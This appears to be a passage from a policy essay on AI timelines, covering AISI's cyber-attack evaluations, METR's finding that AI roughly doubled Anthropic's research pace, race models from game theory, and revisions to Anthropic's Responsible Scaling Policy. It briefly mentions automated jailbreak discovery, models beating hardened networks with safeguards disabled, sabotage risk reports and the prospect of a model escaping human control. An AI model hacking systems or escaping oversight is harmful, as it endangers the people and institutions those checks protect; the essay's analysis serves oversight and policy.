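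Real companies would be harder to attack, because the hardest network had no active defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the result is worrying for anyone who planned to wait for a first success on that network, because GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never beaten it and GPT-6 Astra beat it every time.

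Tests made up of many separate problems gave more warning. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of hacking ability, Sol already solved 14–17% of the problems at each of three levels. Astra solved 63% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any at the "Elite" level, so the test can still measure progress.

A trend can also speed up while people are planning around it. AISI measures AI models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete with 80% reliability, much as METR does for software. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then beat the projections.

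Suppose a government plans to act when models can do tasks one-eighth as long as the ones it considers dangerous. Task length would then have to double three more times to reach the dangerous level, which would take 24 months on the November estimate and 14 on the February one. A response that takes 18 months would be ready six months early on the November estimate but four months late on the February one. To get 18 months' warning on the February estimate, the government would have to act at about one-fourteenth of the dangerous length, when the danger would seem much more remote.

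A lab's own plans may not give much warning either, because a lab can build a model that is much better at hacking without setting out to. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

### How long a response takes

Labs can respond faster than Congress, but their biggest security projects are slow too. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an unusually detailed public archive of targets from its safety roadmap, shows that in May 2026 the company doubted it could move to isolated networks "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". It also postponed an inventory of the parts it would need, due in mid-May, until the end of September because more basic security work took priority. By October it had built prototypes and planned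 to run some models in isolated environments soon.

Early in 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who helped write Anthropic's safety policy, saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers within two years unless the company paused or drastically slowed AI development. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need such protection in that time.

Defenders also have to plan for open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found that recent ones were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. Once a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack, that gap is a rough guide to how long defenders have to prepare before open models can do the same. AISI warns that open models may not match closed models' latest jumps on the same schedule.

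| Change or response | Time |
|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rises from about 5% to 97.6% | 14 months |
| AI goes from beating AISI's small network to beating its hardest | Less than 8 months |
| Open-weight models catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Anthropic moves to isolated networks, as it saw things in May 2026 | Probably more than 1–2 years |
| Congress passes a major law | Often several years |

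The first two rows overstate the warning, because a 5% score in July 2025 was not clear evidence that models would soon solve nearly everything.

AI can shorten some lead times. Anthropic finished an automated system for finding "jailbreaks", tricks that get past a model's safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. In 24 to 48 hours, the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. This is encouraging for technical work that a lab can hand to its models, but it does not speed up legislation.

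### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public tests also lag behind what labs know, because labs use their models internally before releasing them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on what was happening inside a lab. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

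The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, and included models that Anthropic had never released. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

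METR also drew on other evidence, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's team was not unanimous about the doubling, and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

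Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The assessment is good evidence that progress sped up, but readers have to take much of the case for a doubling on trust.

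Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to believe that the company made a single jump and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue this. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

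A doubling of overall progress may also be a late sign. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total, or 2 to 3 times once she allows for uncertainty about the speed-up. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally:

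progress in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, labour therefore has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so making research 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times as much, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Her 2.5-to-3 range implies that between half and two-thirds of the earlier progress came from better methods. If so, by the time AI had sped up overall progress by 30%, it would already have multiplied researchers' effective labour by 2 to 2.6. A trigger based on labour could therefore go off much earlier than one based on overall progress.

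Labour is harder to measure. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. An earlier randomised trial by METR supports that caution, since experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools while believing that the tools had made them faster.

### A threshold met on expectation

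Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic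 risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a document dated November 9 said Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The November 9 and 10 statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

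The words "or expects" let Anthropic act before the measurements were conclusive. This is sensible for a danger that speeds up, because by the time a lab is sure about one model, it may be using the next. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and the company decides when it has one. If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the declaration came almost four months late, which is longer than the three months the dormant testing rules in the earlier example needed to take effect.

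### Karnofsky's grey zone

A lab that measures 1.97 against a threshold of 2 can't show that it is safely below the threshold or that it has crossed it. Karnofsky describes a similar problem for risk as a whole, a "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, but nobody can make a broadly convincing case that it is high.

Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. These include filters against using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and better security for model weights. The company activated them because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite considerable work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

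Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single line that would come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to win support for global action. He thinks a lab that paused alone in the grey zone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

This argument is convenient for his employer, which rewrote its policy to make fewer binding promises, but the ASL-3 example is still hard to dismiss. If nine months of research couldn't settle a fairly specific question about weapons, it will probably take longer to show whether a future model would try to escape human control. People who wait for proof may not get it until the harm occurs.

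Anthropic acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, so its safeguards were running for at least nine months before anyone could have proved that they were needed. The drawback is that they may turn out to have been unnecessary.

### What could lengthen the warning

Governments can measure AI capabilities far better than they could a few years ago. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems by its first trends report, in December 2025. Its estimate of the doubling time was soon out of date, but the institute found the error itself and published a correction within months. It has also learned that test results depend on how much computing an AI agent is allowed to use, so a test with too low a limit can make a dangerous model look harmless.

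Outside evaluators have found problems before companies acknowledged them. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions, partly because the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. METR made this judgement six months before Anthropic declared its threshold met. However, METR worked at Anthropic by invitation, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

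Confidential reporting rules could reduce this dependence if they covered internal test scores and the date when most of a company's staff began using each new model. Mowshowitz supports a faster remedy, in which Congress would subpoena what Anthropic knows. Either measure would let governments see the evidence without waiting for a product launch, though neither would settle how to interpret it.

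### Which triggers have worked

Triggers that apply when a danger can't be ruled out have the best record so far, at least when the response was ready and not too burdensome. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the clearest example. Karnofsky believes that the company's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks without something like its policy, because many different teams had to cooperate to meet the target. He is an insider, but his account is consistent with what the company did.

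Fixed tests have done much worse, because models outgrow them. According to a thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong, one Anthropic system card reported that all the company's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. Such tests can reassure people while models fail them, but they give little information about how much danger remains once models pass. Results on an all-or-nothing test like AISI's hardest network can also go from no successes to complete success in one step.

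A threshold on the pace of research is more promising, and Anthropic's would have worked better with a different rule for uncertainty. If the company had to act once the upper end of an outside evaluator's range passed two, an estimate just below two, with any realistic margin of error, would have required action in August. The company would sometimes act unnecessarily, so the rule suits precautions that it can later relax.

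No trigger has yet given enough warning to complete the slowest measures. Protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service, for example, probably takes longer than the time between the first signs of a new capability and its arrival, so a lab that wants this protection in place by then has to start before the signs appear.

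## Does an unknown date make rivals race?

Starting expensive security work before any danger appears gives a lab's rivals a chance to pull ahead, so the lab may put the work off and race instead. An unknown date could make this worse, since a lab that thinks advanced AI might arrive next year is unlikely to wait for a two-year project.

Labs and governments are unsure about three separate things: when transformative AI will arrive, how close their rivals are, and how much the winner will gain. Two labs that both expect AI in March 2029 could still race because neither knows who is ahead. Labs with no idea of the date could see no need to race if finishing second will earn them nearly as much as winning. Researchers have built several mathematical models of AI races, and most leave out uncertainty about the date.

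### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

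Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety.

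If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses its safety level based on the capability gap, Δ, between itself and the runner-up. It sets safety at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes hardly any precautions.

The table shows the chance of disaster in a race, calculated with their formulas. Here μ is 2, so capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

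| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance makes the race safer because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI researchers were close to this position, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Not knowing how hard AI is to build also makes its arrival date uncertain, so in this model the ignorance behind uncertain dates reduces racing. Today's labs can compare benchmark scores, so they probably know much more about where they stand.

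The model assumes that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the leader can lose. It varies how "decisive" a race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.5 has a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 95% chance when it is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win the race.

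Luck also changes how information affects safety. Two states that can see each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive. Outside audits of labs could therefore make a race safer when a few months' lead matters little, but more dangerous when that lead would decide the winner.

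A wide gap doesn't always make a race safer, though. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a state that has fallen behind holds back from a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a wider gap makes that race riskier when the rivals are strongly hostile.

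The atomic bomb shows why it helps to distinguish these unknowns. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. They then spent far more, and eventually went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared it might ignite the atmosphere. They raced harder as they became surer of the date, but better forecasts don't fully explain the change, because the United States had also entered the war by then. The Americans also still didn't know how much progress Germany had made. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

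### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models time directly, as a race lasting *W* rounds. Teams share an ordinary benefit *b* each round, such as income from current products, and the first to finish the race also wins a large prize *B*. Careful teams pay for safety precautions. Careless teams move *s* times as fast but may lose everything in a disaster. Teams tend to copy whoever is doing best.

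In a short race, the prize is worth far more per round than the ordinary benefit, so almost everything depends on speed. Two careful teams can each expect half the prize, *B*/2, over *W* rounds. Two careless teams finish *s* times sooner but keep their winnings only if they avoid disaster. Both teams are better off being careful if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless team beats a careful one, so caution spreads only if the risk is higher still, above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

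If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, carelessness is better for everyone in the model, and above 78%, teams learn to be careful on their own. Between the two, everyone would gain from caution but most teams race anyway, so Han and colleagues favor regulation there. This middle range widens as the number of teams grows.

In a long race, the ordinary benefits matter more than the prize, and careful teams usually do better. When the risk is low, teams can even be more careful than is good for society. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know whether a race is short or long, but not exactly when it will end.

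That is awkward for anyone planning around AI, because forecasters disagree about precisely this. The model assumes that teams know the length of the race, but it is easy to see what might happen if they didn't. Take the values Han's team used in their examples, a prize of 10,000 and an ordinary benefit of 4, and suppose a lab gives a 100-round race a 20% chance and a million-round race an 80% chance. The prize is then worth about 20 per round on average, five times the ordinary benefit, so the lab has good reason to act as if the race is short. With a prize of 1,000, the average would be only about 2, and the ordinary benefit would matter more. An unknown date can encourage racing, then, but mainly when it leaves room for an early and enormous prize. (This uses average payoffs per round, as the model does, so the long race gets no extra weight for having more rounds.)

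### How an unknown ending can help

Game theory also gives a reason to think an unknown date could make rivals cooperate. Suppose two labs decide every year whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

If both labs know which year is the last, cooperation breaks down. Nobody can punish a lab for racing in the final year, so both will race. That means neither has anything to lose by racing the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

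Now suppose nobody knows the last year, but there is a chance *h* that each year is the last, because decisive AI arrives and ends the game. Each lab holds back until the other races, and then races forever. The game lasts 1/*h* years on average, so holding back is worth 3/*h*. A lab that cheats gets 5 this year and 1 in each later year, of which there are (1 − *h*)/*h* on average. Cheating doesn't pay if

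3/*h* ≥ 5 + (1 − *h*)/*h*,

which is true when *h* is 50% or less. In other words, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

A bigger reward for cheating makes cooperation much more fragile. If a lab gets 20 instead of 5 for racing alone, the chance of another round has to be at least 89%, so cooperation breaks down when the yearly chance of decisive arrival is above about 11%. For any reward *T*, the highest yearly chance of arrival that still allows cooperation is 2/(*T* − 1).

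| Reward for racing alone | Highest yearly chance of arrival at which cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 10.5% |
| 50 | 4.1% |
| 100 | 2.0% |

If transformative AI ends the game, Ord's forecast of about 4% a year would allow cooperation even with a reward of 50. Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures imply about 15% a year for 2029–2032, which is too high for cooperation with a reward of 20. If the chance of arrival before 2028 is 65%, one end of Lifland and colleagues' November range, cooperation fails even with the original reward of 5.

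A race with a 10% yearly chance of ending lasts ten years on average, and a reward of 20 is just enough for cooperation to survive. If both labs instead knew that the race would last exactly ten years, they would race from the start. Better forecasts would help planners in most ways, but by this logic a very precise forecast could do harm.

People in experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had people play games of this kind for money. They cooperated 9% of the time in one-off games and more often, though still only 38% of the time, when there was a three-in-four chance of another round. They also cooperated more when the ending was random than when they knew it in advance, even though the games had the same expected length. This is good evidence about the effect of a known ending, though the players were anonymous and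 had only a few cents at stake.

The example leaves out a lot. It has only two equal players, who see each other's choices after every round and know the payoffs. Racing doesn't bring arrival closer, and nobody risks a catastrophe. A player who cheats collects the whole reward at once, whereas a real lab that cheated would only improve its odds of winning. Even when cooperation is possible, two labs that expect each other to race will still race.

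Cooperation is much easier to sustain when rivals notice cheating quickly. If the labs could respond within a month instead of a year, and all the payoffs shrank in proportion, cooperation with a reward of 20 could survive a yearly chance of arrival of up to about 74%. But real labs use their models internally before releasing them, which delays detection. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a longer delay before rivals can see a new capability makes cheating more attractive, because the cheat can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts.

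### When both sides fear disaster

If one accident could destroy both labs, winning the race may no longer be the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the stag hunt game, in which two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. Either can catch a hare alone and get 3, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who hunts the stag. But a hunter should go for the stag only if the partner is at least 75% likely to do the same, so two hunters who both prefer the stag can still settle for hares if they don't trust each other enough.

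Some lab leaders have described their own position this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds on these answers with a model of two firms whose progress might end in a disaster for both. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. But if the firms have little trust that the other is rational enough to stop, they race until the disaster happens. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because each firm wants to see its rival stop first.

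*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also lets firms change speed as safety research catches up. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they might race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, and when it is high, racing is no longer stable. A government that thinks AI is fairly safe would therefore behave very differently from one that thinks it could be fatal, even if they agreed on the date.

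### What labs and governments have done

The US government's 2025 AI plan aims for global dominance and gives no date for advanced AI. When labs explain why they can't slow down much, they mostly talk about each other. Anthropic and OpenAI both said their recent delays hurt their competitive position.

These explanations are convenient, because a chief executive who blames rivals doesn't have to admit to wanting the money or the power. But dates alone also don't easily explain what the labs did in autumn 2026. Forecast dates moved much closer between August and November, which should have made the repeated game harder to sustain, yet no all-out race followed. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, other AI leaders soon supported him, and two leading labs accepted tiny delays. The labs may simply have become more frightened as AI improved.

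In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the racing comes from competition. Gan models three labs going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top experts at everything. If the labs race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A shared limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would extend the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%.

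Labs race in Gan's model even though it includes no uncertainty about how long the transition will take at a given speed. They race because they want to win the commercial contest and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. The contest explains about 65% of the difference in risk on average, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These figures are less reliable than they look, because Gan assumes how fast the labs race and then sets the strength of the contest to match.

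Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies committed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. According to Gan, the audits could reduce risk, but each lab would still gain as much as before from going faster.

### Two summits

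Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. In September they set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which quotes both governments' official statements. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that they reached no binding agreement and that Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

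In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the US and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but that the US had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

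Both governments agreed to steps that don't slow their AI development. An incident channel is useful no matter when AI arrives or who is ahead, so agreeing to one reveals little about whether either side would slow down. Xi's support for coordination isn't strong evidence of restraint either, since the country that is behind has the most to gain if both slow down. The export limits reveal more, because they make sense mainly as a way to stay ahead. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). A leader who sees no such threat has little reason to give up a lead, even if the rival is trustworthy and the date is known.

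### Date, rivalry or prize?

Commercial rivalry seems to explain the labs' behavior best. If they believed that a few weeks' lead would decide everything, Anthropic and OpenAI would have been reckless to give up any time. They behave more like companies that can tolerate losing some ground but not falling far behind. Governments' behavior is harder to explain this way, because they don't compete for AI customers. Their talk of dominance and their limits on a rival's chips fit the hope of winning a large strategic prize, or the fear that someone else will win it.

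Uncertainty about the date is the weakest of the three explanations. It matters mostly because it leaves open the chance of an early win, which a lab or government that expected little from winning could ignore. Better forecasts alone are therefore unlikely to stop a race, and they could speed it up if they showed that the finish was close.

Making victory less valuable is more promising. In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings immediately, because none of them can get ahead. In practice, foreign rivals would read the findings too. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager propose a narrower bargain in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is very large, though, the bargain works only for some gaps between the two countries, so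 a government may first have to find out how far ahead or behind it is.

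## What happened to the labs' safety plans

In 2023 Anthropic promised that, regardless of its rivals' actions, it would stop building stronger AI models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in 2026, largely because of its rivals. Anthropic has published every version of the policy containing these commitments, along with a log of changes. These documents are the best public record of how a long-term safety commitment fares as more advanced AI gets closer.

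### The promise of 2023

Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments (Anthropic, 2023). If a model reached a specified capability, the company would take specified precautions. The policy grouped these capabilities and precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Models at the time needed ASL-2 precautions. A model would need ASL-3 precautions if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone.

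Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if a model's abilities outgrew the precautions, until the precautions caught up. A footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, describes an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part.

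This was a reasonable way to plan without knowing the date. Anthropic defined only the next level of precautions because it thought definitions of later levels would almost certainly not last. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3. It expected ASL-3 to become a difficult constraint within a year or two, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, 20 months after making that forecast, so the forecast was about right.

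### Small changes before the large one

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the emergency exception in its safety plan so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The company also began running its full tests every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

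In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) before reaching the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. On May 14, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, it decided that the security standard for that level need not stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which logs both changes, explains the second by saying that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at ASL-3 came from users getting around the safeguards.

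Each explanation is plausible. But both changes in 2025 relaxed requirements just as they were about to apply, and any company that can edit its own rules will be tempted to loosen them at that point.

Something similar happened in February 2026. At the time, Anthropic's policy required a written case that misalignment risks were under control once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) judged that its newest model had not reached that threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in a new version of the policy. It had, however, promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for each stronger model, and it published one for this model.

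### What became a recommendation

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that the split is needed because of a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

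Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It must also publish a risk report every three to six months, and the report must include the more dangerous models it uses internally. It must publish a roadmap of safety goals too, but these are "not hard commitments".

Most of the demanding standards are now recommendations. They apply to AI that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. Anthropic thinks every developer of such AI should make a strong argument that:

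- nobody, including a team backed by a powerful state, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model;
- malicious insiders couldn't do so either, even if one of them were the chief executive;
- the model itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The first of these would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, which means protection against theft by states. Anthropic will campaign for these standards but won't promise to meet them alone.

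An appendix on competitors makes three conditional promises:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a model of this kind, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong safety argument, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their level of safety, and to delay until it can |
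| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A developer with a long lead has time to be careful, as in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. But US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may never have clear evidence of such a lead. The second promise lapses if even one rival is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell whether any are. The company accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't meet its own standard, but now it has to pause only if it knows a good deal about other companies.

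Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. It added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. It also rewrote the threshold for AI-accelerated research twice. The threshold is now met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of overall progress has doubled, or is expected to, plausibly because of AI. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. If a normal year of extra computing power and better methods brings a ninefold increase in scale, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The July version also excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold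 had "proven difficult to operationalize".

On November 10 the company announced that it had met this threshold. A very similar threshold triggered the old policy's most demanding security requirements, so under that policy Anthropic would probably have had to pause or use its escape clause. The new policy required it to pursue its roadmap and get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on a model that met the threshold. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks, but the policy doesn't seem to have required that.

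### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been arguing for it since February 2025. His main reason was that Anthropic might need to keep out state-backed thieves within two years. He thought it could do this only by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be much the same. RAND's researchers had described the highest level on their scale as currently impossible.

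Karnofsky helped devise scaling policies in 2023, and even then he doubted that this kind of security was possible if AI came very soon. But he thought it was still worth agreeing that the security was desirable and starting work on it. He expected companies to revise the targets if necessary, and didn't expect people to treat the policies as promises that were very difficult to change.

The old policy also put pressure on the people assessing risk. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic might have to stop work while its rivals carried on. This gave the company a reason not to look very hard for danger. Karnofsky doesn't think the assessors made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure to find that models were below the thresholds.

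His last argument is that a less ambitious target can produce more safety because it motivates staff better. In his view, ASL-3 worked because it was ambitious but possible, so staff in many departments could see what they had to do. The next level was so daunting and vague that teams could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope that models wouldn't reach the threshold soon. This is a fair point about the security teams, but it doesn't show what should happen if a model becomes dangerous before they finish.

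### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke its promise, and that this will make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. He still thinks Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it wouldn't keep the promise. Oliver Habryka, a critic he quotes, thinks that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should be held accountable.

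Anthropic's policy always allowed for revision, but staff gave the impression in conversation that it was firmer than that. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some said it would pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. When someone complained in an online discussion that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that they were very clear and quoted the commitment. Hubinger maintains that he was describing what the conditions were, and never said that they couldn't change.

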